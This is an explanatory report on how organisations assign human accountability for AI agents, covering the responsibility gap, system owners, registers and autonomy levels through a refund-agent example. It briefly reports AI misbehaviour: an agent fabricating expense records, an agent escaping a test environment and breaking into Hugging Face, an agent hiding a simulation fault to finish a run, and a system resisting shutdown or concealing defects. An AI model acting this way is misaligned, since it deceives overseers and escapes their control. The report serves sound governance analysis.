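# Human accountability for what AI agents do in organisations

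## What it means to answer for an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools. Organisations use agents to send payments, issue refunds, change program code and update customer records, often without a person approving each step. When one of these actions goes wrong, the customer, the auditor or the regulator will want a person to be accountable for it, which means being obliged to explain the action and bear the consequences.

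In *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?*, a paper from the consultancy BCG, Kleppe, Mills and colleagues (2025) describe how an agent works in a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, plans how to reach a goal, carries out the plan through software tools, and repeats these steps until it determines that it has reached the goal. A "co-pilot", by contrast, responds to a person's prompts, and a person typically checks the result.

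Older business software follows a procedure that somebody wrote, such as paying a refund if the item came back within 30 days and refusing it otherwise. A programmer can point to the line that produced a wrong payment. An organisation gives an agent a goal, and the agent chooses the method, which may be one that nobody had in mind. Kleppe and colleagues retell a case in which researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon asked an agent to make a spreadsheet from expense receipts. The agent could not process the data, so it filled the file with plausible false records, including invented restaurant names.

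Autonomy is how far an agent may choose and carry out steps without a person's approval. It is separate from capability. A mediocre model with direct access to the payment system may have much more autonomy than a brilliant one that can only draft replies for a clerk.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day, 900 of them for less than £50. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, and pays or refuses. If it misreads the policy in a way that affects one request in fifty, it makes 20 wrong decisions a day and about 600 a month, most of them too small to attract attention. People make mistakes too, but Kleppe and colleagues point out that co-workers can usually catch a person's mistake before it has happened many times, while an agent could repeat the same one thousands of times before anyone stops it.

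### How many organisations use agents

MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries in spring 2025. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* that 35% of organisations had already adopted agentic AI and another 44% planned to do so soon. But only 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organisation, and 35% expected this within three years. The adoption figure may be overstated, because BCG's (2025) press release on the same survey described the 35% as companies "exploring" agentic AI, which could mean a trial in one department.

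Newer surveys show growing use of AI agents, mostly in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. In November, Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own.

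Surveys of this kind tend to give high estimates. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, warns that estimates of AI adoption vary substantially with the method, and that surveys of senior executives give much higher rates. The US Census Bureau, whose survey is nationally representative, found that only 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026, and around 37% of those with at least 250 employees, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Probably only a minority of businesses therefore use agents that make decisions alone, and large companies account for much of the growth. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) adds that the integration of agents into workflows more than doubled in a year while oversight and accountability lagged far behind. BCG sells advice on that problem, but the 87% in Pogorelec's title is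 consistent with its finding.

### Doing, answering, blame and liability

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about a wrong refund can switch between them without noticing. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish some of these meanings with the example of a scientist who drops a glass tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she caused the deaths, but people would not normally condemn her. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is to blame. In both cases, her job gave her a duty to keep the laboratory safe.

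At the retailer, the agent issues the refund, but accountability is something a person owes to somebody else. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) take their definition from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, who describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. For a refund, the forum might be a director, an audit committee or a regulator. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies nearly the same test to AI systems and concludes that too many fail it, because people cannot question them, discuss the answer with them or sanction them.

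Blame is a moral judgement on somebody who did wrong. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on a company even when no employee behaved badly.

Accountability, blame and financial loss often fall on different parties. A manager may have to account to her director for a refund that she never saw and for which nobody could fairly blame her. A clerk may deserve blame for approving an obvious fraud, while the company bears the loss. The practical difference for an organisation is that it can decide who is accountable before anything happens, whereas blame comes only afterwards, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

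### The responsibility gap

To blame a person fairly, others usually have to show that she could have acted differently and that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines undermine both conditions.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator, by switching it on, accepts responsibility for using it that way. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine upsets this division because its rules change while it runs. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and considerable money is lost. No operator told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted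 it, because the software adjusts itself to the traffic in the building. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of the design. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be fairly blamed, which Matthias calls the responsibility gap.

He did not think human supervision would close it, because some machines work too fast for a person to follow and others have information the supervisor lacks. He gave the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, and remarked that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines.

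Matthias's argument needs some adjustment for today's agents. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that a call to a language model often carries nothing over from earlier calls unless developers add that continuity. A refund agent without it does not learn on the job as the lift does. But Matthias also pointed out that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned just by reading its internal numbers, and that the machine's behaviour depends on surroundings its maker cannot foresee. Both points apply to an agent that receives 1,000 differently worded messages a day.

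The main reply, from Lauwaert and Oimann, is that losing control does not by itself remove responsibility. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He controls nothing during the seizure, but he knew of the risk, weighed it against his wish to drive, and chose to drive. People who knowingly take a risk answer for the harm if it happens. The same goes for the owner of a self-driving car. He cannot predict which accident will happen, but he knows what kinds can, or has a duty to find out.

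People at the retailer likewise decided to let the agent pay refunds and set its limits, and they can withdraw it. They can also foresee some wrong refunds. DeBardeleben makes a similar point about a case from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody directed each of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions, but people at OpenAI had instructed it to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

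The reply works for harm that people could foresee. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Their example is also hard to apply to companies because it involves only one person, a driver who knows the risk, makes the choice and sits at the wheel. In a company, different people often fill these roles. The manager who chose the agent may not understand how it fails, and the clerk who watches it had no say in the choice.

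Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when several people contribute to a harm and it is hard to tell who was responsible for what. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, a second person had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Lauwaert and Oimann insist that this is not a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible and the difficulty was in working out each person's part. They are right about the distinction, but it does little to help a customer who needs someone responsible to reply.

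Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic. From earlier literature and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they conclude that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible until the arrangement changes. They turned the conditions that make it impossible into 20 diagnostic questions, applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and detected 17 of the 20. Nobody could identify the agent's operator in the incident they examined, so this is close to the worst case they could have chosen. A retailer, by contrast, has a registered address, a payroll and a contract with its supplier, and it can change its own arrangements.

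### Why the agent cannot fill the gap

An agent can produce an explanation when asked, but it cannot bear consequences. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the term "accountability asymmetry" to describe how the consequences of a bad action fall on the people and institutions responsible for the system, not on the component that selected the action.

An employee who handles refunds knows before she acts that she may lose pay, her job or her reputation over a dishonest one. An agent has no career or standing to protect. The retailer can usefully adjust the model, restrict its tools or switch it off, but the prospect of these measures did not restrain the agent when it paid the wrong refund. Lauwaert and Oimann reach a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. They argue that punishment has a point only if its target can feel or suffer, and they see no such capacity in present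 machines.

Being able to predict the consequences of its actions is also not enough for an agent to answer for them. DeBardeleben describes an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent may predict that loosening the error tolerance will hide the underlying fault, and still do it because its goal is to get the run to finish.

DeBardeleben's argument is conceptual. He does not measure how far the fear of sanctions restrains employees, and he concedes that this pressure is often weak and not always fair. An agent can also have an advantage over a dishonest clerk, who might send refunds to a friend, because it has no personal ties and no use for the money. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did, the retailer may be better off overall even though sanctions cannot deter the agent, but it still needs somebody to explain the remaining mistakes.

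DeBardeleben himself raises the objection that liability may be the whole answer, since we hold the people and companies behind an autopilot responsible, not the autopilot. He largely agrees, but points out that liability affects the agent only through what the company does in response. Unless the company responds to the threat of a claim with limits, records and checks that work before the money leaves, liability only makes it pay afterwards.

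Some researchers would rather make the agent itself punishable. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, draw on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a judgment when the owner is out of reach. A court could seize an agent's operating funds in the same way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and argues that human accountability can deal with only a small share of the problems agents will cause, so the law will have to give agents themselves incentives. That argument assumes that agents have their own goals and pursue them in ways their principals cannot predict.

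DeBardeleben allows that future systems might respond to penalties, but doubts that anyone should build systems that do. A system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. The comparison with ships is also of little use for a company's own agent, because Leibo and colleagues mainly have in mind agents whose owner is dead, unknown or beyond reach. The refund agent has a known owner, the retailer, and any funds a court took from the agent would be the retailer's money.

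### Who might answer for a wrong refund

Accountability therefore falls to people. At the retailer, four parties might have to answer when the agent pays a refund it should have refused. They differ in what they controlled and what they could have known.

| Who | What they controlled | What they could know |
|---|---|---|
| The manager who approved the agent | Whether to use it, for which refunds, and when to stop | That some refunds would be wrong, but not which |
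| The engineer who configured it | Its instructions, its tools and its technical limits | How it behaved in testing |
| The clerk who reviews its work | The refunds that reach the clerk's screen | The details of those refunds |
| The vendor that sold it | The design of the product | Its general weaknesses, but little about this retailer's customers |

The clerk is nearest to the payment but had the least influence over the system, and so could become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The vendor may owe the retailer something under their contract. But the retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and a dispute with the vendor over compensation would not settle who inside the retailer has to explain the refund.

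If Lauwaert and Oimann are right, the manager is the most natural person to answer for the agent, since she decided to run it and can withdraw it. But she may remember only that she approved a software purchase, and nobody has told her that she is responsible for explaining the refunds.

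## Naming an owner for each AI system

The manager who approved the refund agent is more likely to answer for it if the retailer tells her beforehand that this is her job. She is then its owner, the named person accountable for an AI system's purpose, limits and outcomes. An organisation that wants an owner for every system has to decide what counts as a system and find the ones it uses. It then has to name an owner for each, record the name, review the record, and transfer the role when the owner leaves.

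The Australian Government has made most of these steps compulsory for its own departments. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. The policy's section on scope, *Implementation* (2025), requires all "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", broadly the bodies that are legally part of the government itself, to apply it. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The policy covers AI in general, most of which is much simpler than an agent that pays out money, so a company that copies the policy will have to add to it.

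### Finding the systems

An organisation cannot name an owner for an agent it does not know it has. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals on behalf of Token Security, which sells security for AI agents. According to the Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 82% of respondents had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once.

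The Alliance sees a contradiction here, because 68% also expressed high confidence that they could see their agents. But some of these respondents may have been right, because a company that searches carefully will find more unknown agents than one that never looks. For the same reason, a company that has found none has more cause to worry than one that has found some.

Unknown agents most often appeared in internal scripts and automation (51%), on AI platforms where staff can build their own assistants (47%), in purchased software with built-in automation (40%) and in workflows built by developers (40%). Purchasing records would miss many of these, since an employee can build an agent on a platform the company already pays for, and a supplier can add one to existing software in an update. The retailer could instead list every account that can pay a refund and ask who or what uses each one.

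For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts in companies that were expanding their use of agents. Nearly all of them wanted to start with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Some companies had thousands of agents because simple tools let non-technical employees build their own. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, but a company can follow the interviewees' advice without buying any.

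### What counts as one system

The Australian policy assigns owners to "use cases", which are specific applications of one or more AI systems to achieve an objective or perform a task. If the retailer uses the same language model to decide refunds and to write product descriptions, it has two use cases because the purposes differ. The two can do different kinds of harm and may need different owners. Several agents that work together on one task can be a single use case.

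General-purpose assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, which staff use for many different tasks, are harder to divide into separate use cases. For these products, the Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies either treat the whole product as one complex use case and take the precautions that its riskiest use requires, or register each use separately, with its own owner.

An agency has to register only the AI use cases that fall within the policy. A use case is in scope if its failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm, if it materially influences administrative decisions, if it is designed to use personal, sensitive or classified information, or if the public may deal with it directly or feel significant effects from it without human review. The Digital Transformation Agency can also add a use case that it considers an elevated risk. Early experiments are exempt as long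 as they risk no harm, create no privacy or security problem and do not commit the agency to anything. The refund agent would clearly be in scope, since it uses personal data and customers deal with it directly.

A sensible unit to assign to an owner is one whose purpose a single person can explain, and which that person can stop without also stopping unrelated work. If the unit is as broad as "AI in customer service", its owner may not know that the refund agent exists. If the units are too small, the head of IT might own 200 agents. Reviewing each of them for an hour every quarter would take 800 hours a year, nearly half of her working time, so in practice she will skip the reviews.

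### Who should be the owner

The Australian policy has two levels of accountability. Each agency designates one or more accountable officials, who answer for implementing the policy across the agency, report new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, and act as its point of contact. Each use case in scope also needs an accountable use case owner. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires the owner to register the use case, assess its impact, monitor it regularly, and repeat the assessment when required.

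The standard lets an agency give the official's role to one person or to the chair of a committee, or split it between several posts. It also recommends that agencies consider splitting a use case owner's accountability between business and technology staff. Owners may delegate their actions to other suitable staff. A returns manager under these rules could therefore ask an analyst to carry out the impact assessment, but the manager would presumably still have to answer for the result, because the standard mentions only the delegation of actions.

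#### A person, a department or a committee

Many companies leave responsibility for AI agents with a department. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which asked 228 IT and security professionals who was responsible at their organisation when an agent did something unintended. Of the respondents, 28% named security or IT, 25% named development or engineering, 18% named business or product owners, and 15% were unsure.

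If a department or committee owns an AI system, ownership continues when someone resigns or goes on holiday, and its members together know more than any one person. A committee can also question a manager who is too attached to her own project. But a committee that meets monthly cannot stop an agent on a Saturday night, and each member may assume that another is watching it. When a wrong refund is discovered, a department still has to pick someone to explain it.

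It is usually better for a committee to approve and review systems, and for one person to answer for each. No individual understands the law, the software and the customers equally well, and the Australian standard allows for this by requiring owners to have the relevant skills or be able to get access to them. The refund agent's owner does not have to be a lawyer or an engineer, but she needs to be able to consult one.

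#### Business owner and technical owner

The technical owner is the person or team that runs and maintains the system. If the refund agent pays for a pair of worn shoes because the returns policy is vague about what "unused" means, the returns manager has to settle the meaning. If the agent pays the same customer twice because its connection to the bank timed out, an engineer has to fix it. The customer cannot tell these cases apart, and at first the retailer may not be able to either.

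The Digital Transformation Agency assigns a system owner to each of its own IT systems and an executive sponsor to each AI use case. The two are jointly responsible for safe implementation, monitoring, legal compliance and reducing harm, and both are accountable to the agency's Executive Board. This brings together the necessary knowledge, but because they share all these responsibilities, each can expect the other to act.

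The returns manager should own the refund agent, because she decides what a correct refund is and whether the agent is worth having. The engineer answers to her for keeping it running. A company might reasonably make an engineer the owner of an agent that restarts failed servers, since the IT department both uses and operates it.

### Dividing the rest of the work

An owner cannot do everything herself. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026), a voluntary framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests how an organisation might divide duties between four groups. IMDA published the first version in January 2026, and more than 60 companies commented on it.

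| Group | Suggested duties |
|---|---|
| Leaders, such as directors and department heads | Set goals for the use of agents; define permitted uses and limits on access to data; set the approach to risk and the route for escalating problems |
| Product teams, including engineers | Design, build and test the agents; monitor them in use; teach users how to use them responsibly |
| Security teams | Set basic security safeguards; regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses |
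| Users | Use agents responsibly; attend training; follow the rules; report faults promptly |

IMDA offers this list as an illustration, and it is useful for finding duties that nobody has taken on. But the refund agent could have all four groups in place and still have no owner. The leaders set policy for every agent, while the product team builds what others ask for. No duty on the list covers explaining a particular agent's decisions or deciding that it should stop.

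PwC Singapore fills that gap in a case included in IMDA's framework. The firm built an application that drafts research and analysis sections for internal reports, using three agents that mostly work in sequence. The application has one use case owner, who confirms that it serves a legitimate business need and remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it. A technology risk team advises on controls, such as which data the agents may access. The firm's "AI Factory" builds and maintains the application and monitors the underlying models for changes. Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

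PwC reports no results, so the case shows only that a firm can divide the work this way. It is also an easy case, because a specialist checks each draft before a mistake can do any harm. But when a refund agent makes a mistake, the money goes straight to the customer's bank account, and the agent's owner will often learn of it only afterwards.

Two widely used standards are less specific about ownership. One is ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles. Top management must also make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting back on its performance. One of the controls in the annex is to define and allocate AI roles and responsibilities according to the organisation's needs.

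The US standards body NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. It asks organisations to document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risks, and to make them clear to everyone involved. It says executives should take responsibility for decisions about those risks. The framework also calls for an inventory of AI systems and clear responsibility for deactivating any that do not perform as intended.

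Neither document requires one named owner for each system. A company could probably satisfy both by assigning systems to well-documented teams, so a customer or auditor who sees an ISO certificate should still ask which person owns the refund agent.

### The powers an owner needs

The owner the retailer names must be able to approve the agent's purpose. If the marketing department wants the refund agent to start offering vouchers instead of cash, it should have to ask the owner, who should be free to refuse. The owner also needs to be able to narrow the agent's permissions without waiting for the next software release, for example by excluding electrical goods after a run of wrong refunds.

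The owner must be able to stop the refund agent at any hour, with an engineer on duty who will act on her instruction without seeking anyone else's approval. Elsayed and Jones report that practitioners were "terrified" of agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. The owner also needs staff who can take over, because customers' requests pile up when the agent stops. If the retailer has dismissed all the clerks who used to do the work, she will hesitate to stop the agent even when she should.

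Finally, she must be able to obtain the agent's records, including what the customer wrote, which order the agent looked up and what it paid. Otherwise she cannot explain a refund she never saw. If the agent comes from an outside supplier, her access depends on the contract. IMDA advises organisations to ask suppliers for features such as logs of the agent's tool use, and to consider another product or a narrower use if the supplier cannot provide them. The records must also identify the agent, so it needs its own credentials.

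The Australian standard pays too little attention to the powers a use case owner needs. It advises agencies to choose accountable officials with enough authority and influence to put the policy into effect, but for use case owners it focuses on skills and knowledge. An agency could comply by naming an owner who understands the system's risks but has to ask another branch to switch it off.

Formal authority can also be useless in practice. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* retells a case from a European Data Protection Supervisor brief about Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the help they received. Client advisers had the authority to overrule it, but they had too many cases, too little training and no guidance on when overruling was justified. Some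 local managers discouraged or banned overruling because it attracted attention from their superiors.

The advisers reviewed individual cases and did not own the system, but an owner can end up in the same position if her director treats every pause as a failure. The article suggests counting how often people have overruled a system in the past six months. The retailer could similarly ask an owner when she last refused a new use, removed a permission or paused the agent. If she never has, the agent may have worked well, so the count alone proves little. The retailer would learn more from a drill. It could ask her to stop the agent on a quiet morning, then see how long that takes and whether the clerks can handle the queue.

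### Recording the name

Australian agencies must keep a register of the use cases in scope. For each one they record at least 13 items:

- the name of the use case, a reference number, and a description of what the AI does and why
- the type of AI, its stage of life (discover, operate or retire), and how far the agency has applied the government's technical standard
- the domain and the pattern of use, according to a government classification
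- the owner's name and email address
- the criteria that brought the use case into scope
- the inherent risk rating, which is the risk before safeguards, and the residual risk rating, which is the risk that remains after them
- the date when the agency last updated the impact assessment, if there is one.

Entries for high-risk uses also need the dates of the last and next reviews. Requiring a person's name and email address is a simple but valuable rule, because a department such as "Digital Services" would not be a valid answer.

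However, the register was not made for agents, and it has no required field for the actions a system can take, the other systems it can reach, or the person who can stop it. Elsayed and Jones propose an "agent card" that would cover much of this. It would list the owner, the developer, the tools and other agents the agent interacts with, its abilities, its degree of autonomy, and evidence that it has access only to what it needs. They want software to fill in much of the card so it stays accurate when somebody changes the agent.

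That would suit technical facts, which change often and which people forget to update. Ownership is different, because software can identify who created an agent but not who has agreed to answer for it. The card is also only a prototype, and Elsayed and Jones did not test whether it helps owners keep control.

### Reviewing and transferring ownership

An agent that issues refunds keeps issuing them after its owner leaves, and months may pass before anyone needs to ask her about one. An employee's own unfinished work usually stops when she leaves, and somebody notices. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Many agents keep their permissions long after anyone needs them.

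Under the Australian rules, an agency must notify the Digital Transformation Agency when its accountable officials change, but the standard has no matching rule for when use case owners leave. Under the standard, accountability can change over a system's life, and agencies should keep the register up to date through periodic review. They must also share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. If an owner leaves just after a review, an agency could comply with all of these rules and still have nobody in the role for several months.

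Records of this kind go out of date easily. The Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote the policy, named its AI Branch Manager and its chief operating officer as its two accountable officials in its transparency statement of December 2025. But the list of duties underneath assigns some of them to "the CTO", the chief technology officer. This small slip may have happened because the role changed hands and nobody corrected the list.

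A company can avoid most of the problem by making the register part of its procedure for departing staff. Before the owner's last day, her successor reads the latest review, learns about any open problems, tries out the stop procedure and accepts the role in writing. A named deputy covers any gap between owners. If nobody accepts the role within a fixed period, the company stops the agent. A department that values the agent can easily prevent this by finding an owner. The same procedure should apply when an owner changes jobs within the company or goes on long leave, since she may stay on the payroll but lose her authority over refunds.

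### How far Australian agencies have got

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies until 15 December 2026, 12 months after the policy started, to name their use case owners and create the register. They had six months to adopt a strategic position on AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) said it staggered the dates so that agencies could adopt the new arrangements in line with their circumstances and experience of AI.

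Each agency must also publish a transparency statement about its use of AI. In January 2026, the Department of Social Services' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* listed both the owners and the register as "in development", with a due date of 1 December. The department already had its chief information officer as accountable official, a chief AI officer, and a governance committee that approves use cases, so it filled the senior posts well before it named an owner for each system.

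Other agencies were at different stages. The chief information officer of the NIAA, the agency for Indigenous affairs, is also its accountable official, but the agency had not yet established how it would assess AI risks. Austrade, which promotes Australian exports, keeps an internal register of AI use cases, according to ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline*, a daily record of changes to agencies' statements. The Digital Transformation Agency already had a register and named sponsors before version 2.0 took effect.

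These are the agencies' own descriptions, and the registers are internal, so outsiders cannot check whether a given system has an owner. The statements mostly describe modest uses of AI. The Department of Social Services, for instance, uses it to summarise documents and draft text, does not use it for administrative decisions, and has a person check every output. Even if every agency meets the December deadline, that will show little about how well owners can control an agent that acts alone.

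### How many agents have an owner

Estimates of the share of companies' AI agents that have a defined owner vary widely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports on a survey of 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Only 15% of them said that more than three-quarters of their organisation's agents had defined ownership, and 34% put the share between 26% and 50%. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

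Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Ivanti, an IT software company, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals at organisations with at least 500 employees in February and March 2026, and reports that 85% had a named, accountable owner for every agent and AI workflow in their IT department. But its press release on the same survey (Ivanti, 2026) describes the 85% as having "AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place". This is a much weaker claim, so the figure may not measure ownership at all.

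If it does, both surveys could still be roughly right. Ivanti asked IT staff about their own department's agents, which they probably set up themselves. The Alliance asked about whole organisations, more than half of which had unsanctioned agents. Most ownerless agents may be outside IT, in departments such as sales or finance, where an employee built a useful agent and then moved on.

The same Ivanti survey also suggests that naming an owner often does not make accountability clear, since only 42% of the IT professionals said that it was. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives and found that two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems that they did not fully control. The wording probably inflates the figure, because few executives have full control over anything they are responsible for. But 70% of the executives also said that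 teams across the business were deploying technology faster than IT could track it. Executives cannot control systems they do not know about, and they may take the blame for decisions that others made.

Even technology chiefs who know their agents exist may have little information about them. Boileau, De Pommerol and colleagues surveyed 130 chief information and technology officers for *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, a report from the consultancy Oliver Wyman. Only 10% could describe the core governance information for every live agent when asked, and 60% were adding governance to a large collection of agents they already had.

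All these companies sell products or advice for this problem, and none checked its survey answers against actual registers, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. But the survey results agree that many organisations have agents without owners, and that many owners lack the information or control they need.

If an agent has no owner, anyone who finds it can see the problem, because the owner field in the register is empty. An owner in name only is harder to detect because the register looks complete. A retailer, for example, might discover the problem only when it asks the named owner to stop the agent and she does not know whom to call.

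### The refund agent's register entry

The retailer's entry takes most of its fields from the Australian register and adds those that an agent needs. The names are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and reference | Customer refund agent, AI-014 |
| Purpose | Decide refund requests under the returns policy, and pay those it accepts |
| What the entry covers | The agent, its instructions, and its connections to the order and payment systems |
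| Stage | In operation |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, returns manager |
| Deputy | Colin Reeve, customer service manager |
| Technical owner | Owen Price, payments engineering |
| Actions it can take | Read messages and orders; pay or refuse refunds |
| Personal data | Names, messages, order histories, payment details |
| Who can stop it | Marsh, Reeve or the engineer on duty; clerks then take over the queue |
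| Records | Marsh can obtain them from Price's team, or from the vendor under the contract |
| Reviews | Last: 1 December 2026. Next: 1 March 2027 |
| If the owner leaves | Reeve takes over at once; the agent stops after 30 days unless a successor has accepted the role |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium: mostly small sums, but about 30,000 decisions a month |
| Risk after safeguards | Awaiting assessment |

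Marsh should read the entry and accept the role in writing. Before accepting, she would be wise to ask about the last line, because the remaining risk depends on how large a refund the agent may pay without approval, and nobody at the retailer has decided that yet.

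## Deciding how much an agent may do alone

The retailer needs a grant of autonomy before Marsh can judge the remaining risk. This is a recorded decision that the agent may take stated actions alone, within stated limits, on a named person's authority. A company can easily end up letting an agent act alone without making this decision. For example, an engineer connects the agent to the payment system for a trial, the trial goes well, and someone removes the approval step because it holds up the queue.

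A successful trial shows what an agent can do, but the company still has to decide what the agent is allowed to do. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) bases this distinction on a field experiment in which GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at some tasks but less accurate at another that looked similar. Likewise, a refund agent could handle late parcels well but fail on damaged gifts, even though both requests arrive through the same form. Its record on late parcels is therefore weak evidence for letting it refund damaged gifts.

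Holmström proposes that companies write a "delegation contract" for each workflow, which is an internal record and not a legal agreement. Engineers supply evidence of how the agent performs and fails, and legal, risk and security staff review the terms. The manager who runs the workflow owns the contract, and a senior business manager approves the level of autonomy. The contract lists what the agent may and may not do, what evidence it must have before it acts, when it must hand a case to a person, who can suspend it, and the date of the next review. Holmström reports no trial of the contract, so the case for it rests on his reasoning.

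Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses something similar for its payroll agent, according to a case in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims it may accept, and the largest total it may transfer. Each authorisation covers one pay cycle, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. An agent that issues refunds all day needs a longer authorisation, but that can still have a payment limit and an end date.

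### Weighing the risk

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The table applies IMDA's main factors to the refund agent.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Tolerance of error | Work that needs great accuracy | Moderate tolerance: most sums are small |
| Access to data | Personal or confidential information | Sees names, messages and payment details |
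| Reading or writing | Power to change records as well as read them | Makes payments |
| Reversibility | Actions that are hard to undo | Money goes straight to the customer's account |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Freedom to plan | Using its own judgement instead of a set procedure | Interprets the returns policy case by case |
| Complexity of the task | Many steps, or difficult analysis at each step | Few steps, but some vague rules |
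| Exposure to outside systems | Content that outsiders control | Customers write the messages and may try to trick it |

IMDA also sees more risk when several agents interact, or when an outside vendor runs the agent and the company can see little of how it works.

The framework has no scoring system, so two managers could apply the same factors and reach different ratings. Reversibility is especially hard to rate because it depends on the size of the refund. The retailer can reasonably ask a customer to return £300, but chasing £20 would cost more than it recovers. Small refunds are therefore harder to reverse, although each one does less harm.

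The retailer can avoid some of the risk by using simpler software where that is enough. If the warehouse has scanned a returned item within 30 days, an ordinary program can pay the refund. BCG says other kinds of AI can sometimes provide 95% of an agent's benefits, but it doesn't explain the figure. IMDA says fixed procedures suit some tasks better.

Once a company has set its safeguards, IMDA advises it to assess the residual risk and decide whether to accept it. IMDA's framework does not specify who should accept the risk or in what form. A rating of "medium" is easy to sign but commits the signer to little, because people can argue afterwards about whether events exceeded it. Where the harm is mainly financial, an expected loss per day is more useful.

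### Levels of autonomy

The retailer also needs a way to describe how much a person takes part in the agent's work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role. They treat the level as a design decision, so a developer can run the same model with the same tools at any of the five. Their example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. The last column below applies the levels to refunds instead.

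| Level | Person's role | How the work goes | Refunds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | A clerk decides the case and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the person can take over at any time | The agent checks the order while the clerk writes to the customer |
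| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks a clerk whether scuffed shoes count as unused |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval | The agent prepares a £300 refund and a clerk approves or rejects it |
| 5 | Observer | The person can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays £20 and nobody looks at the case |

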